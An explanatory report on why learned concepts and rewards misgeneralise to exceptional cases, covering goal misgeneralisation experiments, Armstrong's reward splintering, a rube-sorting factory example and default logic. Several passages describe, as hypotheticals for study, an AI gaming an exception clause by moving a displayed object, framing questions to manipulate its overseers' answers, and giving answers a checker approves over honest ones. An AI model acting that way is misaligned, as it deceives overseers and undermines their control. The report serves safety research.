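# Exceptional cases that a learned concept gets wrong when it is extended in the natural way

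## Why training examples leave the extension of a concept open

A machine learning system can learn a category without anyone defining it. Engineers label examples correctly, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its answers match the labels. A system can also learn a reward, which is a number that scores how good an outcome is. When nobody knows how to write the formula for a reward, the system can infer one from choices that people have made. In both cases, the examples cover a small part of what the system will later encounter, so it has to extend the concept to everything else. The obvious extension is usually fine, but it fails on the occasional case that looks as if it belongs and does not, such as a display piece that a sorting machine should not put with the stock.

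A system extends a concept using features, which are properties of a situation that it represents and can base decisions on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary assistant that books flights for a user named Alice and scores each flight on its cost, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night. The assistant looks for weights on these features that reproduce Alice's past choices. Twice she took a direct night flight when every alternative had a stop. Her real preferences, with weights of −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flying, explain both choices. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain them equally well, but an assistant with those weights would act as though Alice prefers expensive flights and night flights. No weights would make the assistant avoid a particular airport, because the airport is not one of its features.

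An input is out-of-distribution to the degree that it is unlike the inputs in the system's training. A list of flights for a new date is barely out-of-distribution for Alice's assistant. A list with two direct flights at the same price, one by day and one by night, is more out-of-distribution because her past choices never covered such a case, and the two sets of weights lead to different bookings for it.

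### Four objects and a fifth

Suppose a system has to sort objects into two bins and represents three features of each.

| Object | Colour | Shape | Surface | Bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | green | round | smooth | A |
| 2 | green | round | rough | A |
| 3 | white | square | smooth | B |
| 4 | white | square | rough | B |

The rules "green to A, white to B", "round to A, square to B" and "A for anything both green and round, B for the rest" all fit every row. But they disagree about a fifth object that is green, square and smooth. The colour rule puts it in A, while the other two put it in B.

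*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts the rules that fit a set of examples. If there are n possible inputs and k possible answers, and the learner has seen m of the inputs, then k^(n−m) rules fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those rules give each possible answer. In the table, n is 8, k is 2 and m is 4, so 16 rules fit. Eight of them give one answer for the fifth object, and eight give the other.

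For example, suppose a function on the integers 0 to 18 has the values 4, 8 and 11 at 4, 8 and 11. These values fit the natural guess, that the function returns its input, but they also fit x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 modulo 19. The first function gives 0 at 0, and the second gives 9.

Experience with earlier problems does not by itself show which kinds of rule tend to work. Ebtekar and colleagues repeat the count with whole problems in place of single inputs and get the same result, since every possible next function is consistent with all the earlier ones. A learner that does better than chance therefore starts with some preference among rules that did not come from the data. This preference is usually called inductive bias.

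### Grue

People tend to prefer the simplest rule that fits the training examples. Applying that rule unchanged to new cases gives what we can call the natural extension. But it is hard to say which rule is simplest, a difficulty the philosopher Nelson Goodman identified in 1955 using an invented colour word.

An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" thus fit the same observations, but the first predicts that an emerald dug up after that date will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

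Goodman introduced a partner word, bleen, which swaps the two colours, to answer the objection that grue is a contrived word with a date hidden inside it. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen as basic words would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so for them green would be the word with a date in it. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares a language with grue and bleen as basic words to a programming language that has no built-in multiplication but does have a built-in function for 17x − y − x² + 2xy.

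The same can be done with the four objects in the table. Suppose we call an object matched if it is either green and round or white and square, as all four are. A system that represents shape and matchedness, but not colour as such, can write the shape rule with a single feature, while the colour rule becomes "A for round and matched, or square and unmatched". If the system represents colour and matchedness instead, the shape rule becomes the longer one. Both vocabularies can describe every object, but the choice of vocabulary determines which rule is shorter, and so which classification of the fifth object is natural.

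Ebtekar and colleagues go further, arguing that any preference among hypotheses can pass for a preference for short descriptions, because one can always design a code that gives the shortest codewords to whatever one already finds likeliest. They propose measuring length relative to the information the learner already has. This seems reasonable, though it means that two learners with different backgrounds can both be right about what is simple. Goodman's riddle remains in dispute. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, offers an answer and warns that getting rid of the word "grue" alone would not be enough.

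### The preference for short rules

A neural network's architecture, training algorithm, random starting weights and training data together determine which rule it learns among those that fit the examples. Nobody chooses its vocabulary by hand. Researchers have repeatedly found that networks tend to learn simple functions, and a standard way to measure a function's simplicity is to count the bits needed to describe it.

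Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set it out as follows. Give every rule f a length ℓ(f) in bits, such that the sum of 2^(−ℓ(f)) over all rules is at most 1. This makes short rules scarce, since at most 2^k rules can have a length of k bits or less. Let f* be the true rule. The learner considers every rule that agrees with f* on all the training inputs and takes the shortest. With n independent training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule it takes has an error rate of at most

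(ℓ(f*) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

on further inputs from the same source. If the true rule takes 100 bits, there are 10,000 examples and δ is 0.01, the bound is about 0.74%. That is a strong guarantee for such a crude preference. It is also an average. A kind of object that turns up once in a thousand can go into the wrong bin every single time without disturbing a bound of 0.74%.

Real training data are noisy, so the shortest rule need not fit them perfectly. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models the network as minimising a total description length, L + N·D, where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule fits imperfectly. For example, a network can tell water birds from land birds by the background of the photograph, which is easy and usually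 right, or by the bird itself. If, to use invented numbers, the background rule is 100 bits long and needs 0.2 extra bits per label, while the bird rule is 1,100 bits long and needs none, the bird rule gives the smaller total only when there are more than 5,000 examples.

By the same arithmetic, a clause for a rare exception saves bits overall only when there are many examples. Suppose the clause adds 50 bits to the rule and saves 5 bits each time the exception occurs. If the exception occurs once in 10,000 examples, it takes 100,000 examples for the clause to save as many bits as it adds.

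More data does not always help, either. In Marty and colleagues' account, a network with enough data can learn even longer rules that exploit quirks of the places the data came from, and these rules fail on data from elsewhere. They describe simplicity bias as both helpful and harmful. They tested the account on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the networks moved from one feature to another in the order their formula predicted.

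Yang and colleagues identify the short rule itself as the danger. Their bound compares the chosen rule with f* only on familiar data. If some rule is shorter than f* and agrees with it on every training input, the learner will choose the shorter rule, however badly it does on other inputs. In one of their examples, the learner must recognize strings that consist of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Among strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify, and a list of those two can be shorter than a procedure that compares the blocks. But the list wrongly rejects 000111. In another example, the learner sees graphs in which two marked points either sit exactly opposite each other on one loop or lie on two separate loops. Checking whether a path connects the points sorts all of these graphs correctly, but it gives the wrong answer when the points share a loop without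 being opposite.

Their experiment trained two small networks of the same design to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One was given the entire written-out working, and the other only the current sub-problem. On workings no longer than those in training, both got at least 99.6% of the answers right. On workings 1.5 to 2 times the maximum training length, the network given only the sub-problem still scored 99.6%, while the one given the entire working scored 14.2%. The proofs concern an idealised learner that always finds the shortest rule that fits the examples, which ordinary training is not guaranteed to do. The experiment suggests that the same problem can occur in ordinary training, but it does not measure how often.

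The ambiguity remains even when every piece of feedback is correct. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training strategy that relies on such feedback and looks only at behaviour can guarantee an honest system. They consider a system that answers questions about the weather. Its developers have measurements to check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but none for sunshine. A system that reports its honest best guess and one that gives whatever answer a human checker would mark as true can earn identical scores in training.

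### What a maze agent takes from its goal

Which feature a network settles on has to be found by experiment. Brown and Young tested this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), using a setting close to the four-row table. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error at collecting reward. Each agent moved through mazes of eight by eight cells, which it saw as images. Every training maze held a goal object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned 1 point, and every other step subtracted 0.1. This training does not determine whether the agent should pursue red objects or crosses.

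Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each and then trained copies of them on a second goal, which gave 108 agents in all. To test an agent, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first in each of 100 runs. They did this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no training goal had. They also trained 190 agents with an irrelevant second object in the maze, bringing the total to 298.

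The agents' choices were still fairly consistent on unfamiliar pairs. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, like a chess rating, and the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour did. Agents kept the preferences they had learned in the first stage of training through the second, even when the new goal lacked the preferred feature. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for it grew stronger and the agent learned less about whatever was new in the second goal.

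They then built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history by tracking ten numbers. Although they fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A variant that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to matter only a little. Such a model is relevant beyond mazes because developers also train language models in stages, and fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task.

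Brown and Young's finding that the agents have stable preferences looks sturdier than their ranking of shape over colour. They used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Which feature an agent prefers probably depends on the particular objects and networks.

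### Three ways to fail on a new case

A system can become incompetent when its input changes, and it then makes little sense to ask what goal it is pursuing. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Langosco and colleagues showed a similar effect in their conference slides, where they changed the contrast of the picture for a game-playing agent.

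In other cases, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed to test how well agents cope with new levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels of this kind and then put the coin in random places. The agent still cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which in training had required the same moves as getting the coin.

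Shah and colleagues later repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained this way earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it had collected coins only by bumping into them. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and attributes the small difference to better dodging. A small change to the training levels can help if one knows what to vary. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2% of the levels had the coin in a random place.

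Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its abilities on new inputs but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason to distinguish this from incompetence. If an agent plans using a model of its surroundings, improving that model makes the agent less clumsy. But if the agent's idea of what is good is wrong, the improvement also makes it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

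A system can learn a useful rule and apply it to a case that the rule does not suit. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked dialogues. In each one, a user asked for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the value of each unknown letter before giving the answer. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns. When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher correctly asked for their values and then answered. When it had none, Gopher still asked a question before answering. Told to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and once the user had supplied the 6, it answered 8. It did this even though Shah and colleagues had stated explicitly in the prompt that the computer gives the value of the expression once it knows all the variables.

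Gopher is an old model, and we can learn little from this example about how current models handle sums, but its structure is useful. Shah and colleagues classify it as goal misgeneralisation, which fits their definition, with "ask at least one question, then answer" as the unintended goal. As in CoinRun, two rules agree in training and disagree later. But "go right" is the wrong goal wherever the coin is, and moving the coin almost anywhere reveals the error. "Ask, then answer" is the right way to treat any expression with an unknown in it, including kinds that the prompt never showed, and it fails only when there is nothing to ask.

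Such a rule is a default rule, which holds unless something marks the case as an exception. An exceptional case fits the learned rule but should be treated differently, and the property that separates it from the ordinary cases is the distinguishing feature. The distinguishing feature of 6 + 2 is that it contains no unknown.

The line between a wrong goal and a misapplied default is not always sharp. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Collecting shields first makes sense while there are monsters around. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after it had destroyed all the monsters. But it collected somewhat fewer than an agent whose goal was simply to collect shields would have, so it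 had apparently learned, in part, that shields are useful only when there are monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include periods without monsters, hardly made this mistake.

It is harder to say whether Gopher had learned part of its condition, because Shah and colleagues measured the probability of its replies and did not look inside the network. Gopher stopped asking questions at the right point when an expression had one unknown or three, which suggests that it kept track of what was still missing. If so, it already had the information it needed for 6 + 2, but its habit of opening with a question overrode that information.

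## The display pieces in the sorting factory

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky invented rubes and bleggs to illustrate how one word can stand for a bundle of properties that usually occur together. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and do not glow in the dark. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. Suppose a factory uses a machine to sort them, and the manager keeps one of each in a display case on the factory floor to show to visitors. A machine that puts every rube it finds into the rube bin will eventually take the one on display. The machine classifies that object correctly, since it is a rube in every respect, but it is not part of the stock to be sorted.

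A reader put this case to Stuart Armstrong as an objection to his account of how a machine should extend a reward to new situations. Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from the fact that properties that used to occur together can stop doing so. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, uses death as an example. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart went along with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain. Now that surgeons can transplant hearts, a police AI with the old definition would arrest them.

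### Armstrong's framework

Armstrong describes a model as three things, M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features. E is the set of environments the model covers, each of which is a combination of feature values. Q is a probability distribution that connects some facts to others. For example, it gives the probability that an object is smooth given that it is red. He kept the definition loose so that it would cover the gas laws and Newtonian mechanics as well as a sorting machine.

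A second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, is a refinement of M if it covers everything that M covers and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. Each environment in M corresponds to one or more environments in M*, and a function q maps those back to the environment in M by dropping the extra detail. For example, the ideal gas law uses pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance. The van der Waals equation adds the volume taken up by a mole of the gas's molecules. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen under the same conditions are therefore the same environment under the ideal gas law but different environments under the van der Waals equation.

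When the model changes, a reward written in the old features has to be rewritten in the new ones. Armstrong calls a reward R* on the new model a refactoring of the old reward R if it matches R on the old cases, meaning that R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* that corresponds to an old environment. Suppose the old reward counts red objects, and the new model also represents whether an object is smooth, cubic and dark. Since rubes have all four properties and bleggs have none, counting smooth objects is also a refactoring, and so is any weighted sum of the four counts with weights that sum to 1. For example, the weights can be −1 for red, 1 for cubic, 0.5 for smooth and 0.5 for dark. A rube then scores 1 and a blegg 0, as before, but a blue cube that is smooth and dark would score 2.

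Armstrong therefore singles out the natural refactorings. These need to agree with the old reward only approximately, but they must be simple to state in the new features, which should themselves be simple. The refinement splinters the reward if the reward has no unique natural refactoring, either because no simple candidate agrees with the old reward or because several do and they conflict. A furry red cube would be enough to cause a conflict, because a reward that counts red objects includes it and one that counts smooth objects doesn't.

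An AI can learn a new feature without its reward splintering. *Reward splintering for AI design*, a later essay by Armstrong, describes an AI that earns reward when people click a button to say they are happy with a conversation. If the AI starts tracking smiles, it may find that smiles and clicks almost always coincide. Its reward could then depend on either, and the choice makes no difference as long as pursuing one also produces the other. The reward splinters when the AI meets people who smile and leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random. Similarly, a sorting machine can begin to represent display cases, and no conflict arises until it finds a rube inside one.

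Armstrong concedes that "simple" and "approximately" are vague here, and he prefers to speak of degrees of splintering rather than a yes or no. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview, he said the mathematics is general enough to produce toy examples in which extending a concept succeeds and others in which it fails. He saw the difficulty of the problem for human values as more an experimental question than a theoretical one. So the framework is best used to describe a failure precisely, and we shouldn't expect it to predict one.

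### "All red objects except this one"

Armstrong allows only natural refactorings because otherwise every new object would splinter every reward. Suppose a factory has a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, and one more rube arrives that is exactly like the others, including the palladium. "Count the red objects" is a refactoring of the old reward, but so is "count the red objects except this one", because the two agree on everything in the old environments and disagree only about the new object. Even keeping the old objects for a few more seconds would splinter the reward, since one could write a version that stops counting at the end of training. A warning of splintering would be useless if every change triggered it, so Armstrong excludes such refactorings as unnatural, much as people dismiss grue.

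The reader accepted this as a general principle and replied that the display case needs such an exception. The machine should leave one particular rube alone, even though it resembles all the others. The reader thought Armstrong's proposals for deferring to people might solve the problem, but worried that a machine might track too few features to notice when the automatic extension is inappropriate.

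The reader has found a real gap, but the two carve-outs differ in length. Picking out one object among a billion by name takes log₂(10⁹) bits, or about 30. If the machine already has a feature for being in a display case, and there are 1,000 features to choose from, then "unless it is in a display case" takes about 12 bits, with about 10 to pick the feature and perhaps 2 for the "unless". The difference grows with the number of exceptions. A list of a million exceptions takes about 11 million bits, because there are so many ways to choose a million objects from a billion, while the clause about display cases still takes 12.

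The two also behave differently if the manager later swaps the displayed rube for a shinier one. A machine that has memorised the old rube's identity will leave it on the conveyor belt and take the new one out of the case, while a machine with the clause will treat both correctly. So the exception is unnatural only in a vocabulary that has no feature for being in the case, and adding that feature turns it into an ordinary rule with one condition. What the machine can do about the displayed rube depends on whether it represents the case and, if it does, on what its training included.

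### A machine with no feature for the case

If the machine represents only colour, shape, surface and glow, then it describes the displayed rube and a rube on the belt identically, as red, cubic, smooth and dark. Its rules can depend only on that description, so it must treat the two alike. It can leave the displayed rube unsorted only by leaving all billion rubes unsorted. The best rule available is to sort everything, which makes one mistake in a billion, and further training cannot improve on it.

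Armstrong imagines a classifier that learns what rubes and bleggs contain only after training. It finds that all the rubes in training contained palladium, whereas many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium. It can then detect that its reward splinters on a feature that neither it nor its human trainer had noticed during training.

However, the machine has to compare its new model with the right earlier one. Suppose it trains on belts in a back room, then works on the whole factory floor for a year, able to detect only colours, and finally gets a camera that can recognize display cases. During that year its reward was "count the red objects on the floor", which included the displayed rube. If it compares its new model with last year's, it finds no ambiguity, because any refactoring has to agree with last year's reward. If it compares the new model with the original training, in which no rube was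 ever in a case, "count the rubes" and "count the rubes outside cases" both fit. Armstrong concludes that a machine should check for splintering against its model of the training environment directly. If it checks one upgrade at a time, a mistake it made because it couldn't detect the case becomes part of what it is supposed to do.

### A case that was always empty in training

If the machine has a feature for display cases from the start but is trained only on rubes from the belt, "sort all rubes" and "sort rubes that are not in a case" both fit every example. The first rule is about 12 bits shorter, so a learner that picks the simplest rule will pick it. Ten times as many examples from the belt would make no difference, because both rules get them all right.

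Armstrong gives an example of the same problem in which a self-driving car learns to take people to the airport by copying expert drivers. In every recorded trip, the passengers arrived alive and the car was yellow. The recordings give the algorithm no basis for treating the passengers' survival as more important than the car's colour.

The machine could treat both rules as natural and ask the manager which one is right. This would save the displayed rube, but the machine would also have to ask about everything else that stayed the same throughout training. It may have trained only in daylight, on weekdays, on a dry floor, with the radio off. With 20 such features, it has 20 questions to ask, almost all of them silly. If the right answer could depend on how the features combine, there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations to ask about.

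The sorting machine can shorten the list by observing its surroundings. In the interview with AXRP, Armstrong describes a task with pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. In the training pictures, the digits are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any curve of either digit, which gives hundreds of features that work equally well. If it then sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, or the reverse, it can work out that the top and bottom digits vary independently, while the left and right halves of a digit do not. In the same way, the sorting machine could skip the question about wet floors if the floor never gets wet.

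This helps less with the display case, because Armstrong's classifier gets many mixed pictures while the factory has only one displayed rube. If the machine waits until a separation is common before asking about it, it will already have emptied the case. But if it asks after a single instance, it will also ask about the first scratched rube and the first rube in a shadow.

*Reward splintering for AI design* suggests a different solution, in which a richer model reunites rewards that a poorer one had separated. An AI that gets reward both for making people happy and for enforcing the law may not know what to do when these conflict. If it develops a feature for human approval, it can see both as things that people approve of, and infer a more general reward that also covers the conflict. For the sorting machine, this reward might be something like "sort what the manager wants sorted". It needs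 no exception, since the manager never wanted the displayed rube sorted. But the machine has to predict what the manager wants in a situation that training did not cover, and it has no more evidence about that from the belt than it had about the case.

### Examples with the right label

If the training data include displayed rubes labeled "leave alone", the machine can learn the exception. Random sampling is a poor way to find displayed rubes. If one rube in a million is in a display case, the chance that 100,000 random examples contain none is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. It takes about 3 million examples to have a 95% chance of at least one. If only one rube in a billion is displayed, a random sample of 100,000 would include it about once in 10,000 attempts. The manager can put a rube in the case and label it in a minute, but only after thinking of the exception.

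One example can be enough for the machine to learn the exception. Suppose it has a million labelled examples and looks for the shortest total description of them, as in the previous section. If it keeps the rule "sort all rubes" and treats the odd label as a mistake, it has to record which of the million labels is wrong, which takes about 20 bits. Adding the clause about display cases takes 12, so the description is shorter with the clause even after a single example. If the machine has no ready-made feature for display cases and must assemble one from coordinates, which takes 30 bits, it needs two examples.

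The label also doesn't identify which property of the displayed rube matters. The rube was behind glass, but it was also motionless, near the entrance and under a spotlight, and a clause about any of these would be about as short as one about the glass. Ordinary rubes near the entrance, labeled "sort", would rule out the clause about the entrance.

Even the right exception clause can fail, because the machine can change whether it applies. *Reward splintering for AI design* warns that a powerful AI's own actions can break correlations that held throughout its training. For example, an AI that learned to enforce the law when the law was fixed might find that it can now alter the law. If the sorting machine earns a point for every rube it sorts from outside the case, it can simply take the displayed rube out, put it on the floor, and sort it from there. The exception has to cover removing the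 rube from the case as well as sorting it.

Lastly, a machine can learn that displayed rubes are different and still get them wrong. Real networks do not carry out the calculation above exactly. A network might add 2 points for looking like a rube, subtract 1.5 for being in a case, and sort any object with a positive total. It would give a displayed rube 0.5 points, compared with 2 for other rubes, and still sort it.

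### Three kinds of distinguishing feature

In all these versions of the factory, the distinguishing feature is that the rube is in a display case. But the machine goes wrong for different reasons in different versions, and we can name the feature according to the reason.

| Kind | Represented by the system? | Why the default rule prevails | What could help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untracked feature | No | The exceptional case looks the same as the ordinary ones | A new sensor or a richer model |
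| Constant feature | Yes | The feature never varied in training, so the shorter rule fit just as well | Examples in which it varies, or a question |
| Outweighed feature | Yes | The feature counts for something, but the default rule counts for more | More examples, or a heavier weight on the exception |

This report introduces the division, which is not Armstrong's, to compare the cases that follow. Some cases will fall between two kinds, such as Gopher's question about 6 + 2. The number of unknowns seems to be a constant feature there, because it never varied in the prompt. But it could also be an outweighed one, because a large language model has presumably read many plain sums in its earlier training.

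### Asking and holding back

Armstrong's main proposal is that a machine should ask for help when its reward splinters, and become cautious in the meantime. To detect this, *Reward splintering for AI design* compares several candidate rewards. Each candidate Rᵢ gets a weight wᵢ, which is higher the better it fits the labelled data and the simpler it is. Let V(R) be the highest score the machine can expect if it does nothing but pursue R. The measure of splintering is then the difference between what the machine could get by pursuing each candidate separately and what it could get by pursuing their mixture:

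Σ wᵢV(Rᵢ) − V(Σ wᵢRᵢ)

This quantity is zero if one course of action is best for all the candidates, and it grows as their best courses of action diverge. When it passes a threshold, the machine detects that its reward has splintered significantly.

Both candidates give 1 point for each of a billion ordinary rubes. For moving the displayed rube, the first gives 1 more point and the second takes 1 away. If the second rule is 12 bits longer and each extra bit halves a candidate's weight, the weights are about 0.99976 and 0.00024. A machine that pursues the mixture takes the displayed rube out of its case, and the measure comes to 0.00024 points out of a billion, which is below any sensible threshold. It would help if the second candidate took away a million points for ruining the display, but the machine could not have learned from the training data that the display was worth so much.

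The machine could instead ask whenever two candidates differ on any single object, even if little is at stake in total. It would then ask about the displayed rube, and one answer would settle the matter. But if one rube in 10,000 is odd, it would also ask 100,000 other questions for every billion rubes. Armstrong's idea works for the display case only if the manager is willing to answer questions on roughly that scale, or if the machine has some other reason to think that display cases matter more than scratches.

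The manager's answer also depends on how the question is worded. The manager will probably say yes to "Should I sort every rube?" and no to "Should I take the rube out of the case?" *Reward splintering for AI design* points out that an AI that can predict how people will answer each version is close to choosing its own reward and having people approve it. The essay proposes training the AI on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but acknowledges that a sufficiently capable AI could eventually influence that training too.

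Caution does better in this case. Armstrong borrows a cautious method from inverse reward design, in which the machine chooses the action whose worst score under any candidate reward is highest. Moving the displayed rube scores −1 in the worst case and leaving it scores 0, so the machine leaves it, however low the weight of the longer rule. But the result now depends on which rules are included as candidates. If they include "sort rubes except at night" and "sort rubes except on wet floors", the machine will stop sorting at night and whenever the floor is wet. Armstrong suggests making the machine more cautious as splintering increases, which brings back the problem of measuring splintering.

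A milder form of caution could help with an outweighed feature. In a comment on *Reward splintering for AI design*, a reader imagines features that apply by degrees, so that something might match a desirable pattern by 84% and an undesirable one by 52%, and suggests giving the bad aspects extra weight. If the machine rates the displayed rube as 84% stock and 52% exhibit, it will sort the rube when it compares the two numbers directly, but leave it alone when the second number counts double. This requires no unusual input and no change of model, but the machine must already rate the rube as an exhibit to some degree.

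### A reward for keeping things as they were

Armstrong has another proposal, aimed at constant features, which are those always present or always absent in training. A learned reward ignores them. An AI that learned to tell happy people from sad people might replace everyone with cheerful robots, since none of the people in its training was a robot and it never had to learn the difference. To discourage this, Armstrong defines a feature-preserving term, log Q(e), where Q(e) is the probability of the environment e under the model of the training environment. The term is close to zero for a typical environment and very negative for a bizarre one.

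Whether this protects the display depends on what the factory looked like during training. Suppose the display case was there throughout training, with a rube in it, and the model assigns an empty case a probability of one in a million. Emptying the case then lowers log Q by about 13.8, using natural logarithms. If we add α · log Q to a reward of 1 point per sorted rube, the displayed rube is safe if α is more than about 0.07.

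But suppose the manager put up the display after training. The full case is then the untypical one, and the machine gains 13.8α points by emptying it, on top of the point for sorting the rube. The term that discouraged the machine from emptying the display in the first factory now rewards it for doing so, because the term favors whatever was normal in training, and the display wasn't there then.

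The formula that Armstrong actually gives is slightly different, and it does worse. He multiplies log Q by the amount by which the old reward falls short of its maximum in training:

(max R − R) · log Q

Suppose the maximum was 1,000 points, and the factory has 999 rubes on the belt and one in the display case. If the machine leaves the displayed rube alone, it is 1 point short, and the product is log Q, which is zero or less. If it sorts all 1,000, the shortfall and the product are both zero, however strange the factory has become. Emptying the case therefore scores at least as well as leaving the rube there, in both factories. Armstrong presents this definition as one of many possible ones, so the flaw is a problem with the formula more than with the idea behind it.

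He also considers the term almost certainly too restrictive as it stands. If time is one of the features, for instance, everything after training is untypical. He suggests adding more positive and negative examples, or explicitly allowing certain features to vary without a penalty. Either would work for the display case, but someone would have to list it. Exempting the case from the penalty would also remove the protection in the factory that had always had the display.

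### What a machine can notice

Another reader doubted that going out-of-distribution and splintering are the same problem. Suppose a classifier has seen only black cats and white dogs, and has learned to tell them apart by colour. When it sees a white cat, only the world has changed, while its features and model are the same. On this view, splintering happens mainly when a system revises its own model. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one might work for the other. The reader answered that one can prevent the first by changing or monitoring the environment, and the second by changing the system. The factory example supports this. The manager can make a constant feature vary by putting a rube in the case during training, but no arrangement of rubes will help a machine that cannot represent the case.

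The same reader recommended avoiding splintering by defining the reward only in terms of sensor readings and commands to the machine's own motors, which keep their meaning however much the rest of the model improves. For example, a sorting machine could earn its points from a counter in the rube bin. That reward would keep its meaning when the machine learned about display cases, but the displayed rube would set off the counter like any other.

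The reader's main objection was that machine learning researchers' many measures of uncertainty are good at suppressing all sorts of failures but won't detect every possible bad situation. Armstrong replied that he was thinking more about how to automate the handling of such situations. Detection would be one part of that, and it would be a matter of degree.

This is a fair answer for constant and outweighed features. If a machine represents the display case, its uncertainty can depend on it, and a lower threshold for asking will catch more exceptions but produce more questions. If the feature is untracked, no threshold will single out the exception, because any measure of uncertainty is a function of the features the machine tracks and so has the same value for the displayed rube as for every identical rube on the belt.

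## Birds that cannot fly and other rules that hold by default

People constantly rely on rules with exceptions, such as "Sort rubes unless they are on display." In the late 1970s and the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers worked out several ways for a computer to reason with such rules. Their standard example was the rule that birds fly.

Suppose we put three sentences into classical logic:

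- All birds fly: ∀x (bird(x) → flies(x))
- All penguins are birds: ∀x (penguin(x) → bird(x))
- No penguin flies: ∀x (penguin(x) → ¬flies(x))

These statements are consistent, but they imply that there are no penguins, since a penguin would have to both fly and not fly. Adding a particular penguin, such as Chilly in course notes from the University at Buffalo, creates a contradiction. Classical logic then allows a program to prove any statement.

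Excluding penguins is not enough to repair the rule "all birds fly", because ostriches don't fly either, nor do dead birds or birds with a wing in a cast. Even with a complete list of exceptions, a program that knows only that Tweety is a bird could not conclude that Tweety flies until it had proved that Tweety is not a penguin, not an ostrich, not dead, and so on.

John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) explains why adding more sentences to classical logic cannot help with default rules. If a conclusion follows from some set of facts, it also follows from any larger set that includes them, because the old proof still works. Logicians call this property monotonicity. A program that reasons this way never has to withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new, whereas a person who assumed that Tweety can fly withdraws that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

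### Reiter's default rule

Raymond Reiter's answer was a new kind of inference rule, written in three parts:

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

The rule means "if x is a bird, and nothing we know rules out that x flies, conclude that x flies". The program has to establish that x is a bird. It can then conclude that x flies without proving it, as long as that is consistent with everything the program knows.

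The example of Chilly goes as follows.

1. The program has the default rule above, and knows that penguins are birds and that Chilly is a penguin.
2. It deduces that Chilly is a bird.
3. Nothing it knows rules out that Chilly flies, so it concludes that Chilly flies.
4. Someone adds the fact that no penguin flies.
5. The program now deduces that Chilly does not fly. The second part of the default rule fails for Chilly, and the program withdraws its earlier conclusion.

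The rule about birds has not changed, and it still gives the right answer for Tweety. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* discusses exceptions alongside several other uses of defaults, including the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats any fact missing from its database as false. If an airline's timetable lists no flight to Oslo on Sunday, we conclude that there isn't one.

### As few abnormal things as possible

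McCarthy kept the ordinary rules of inference and added an assumption about the world. His method, circumscription, is easiest to see in the form he gave it a few years later, with a predicate ab that stands for "abnormal":

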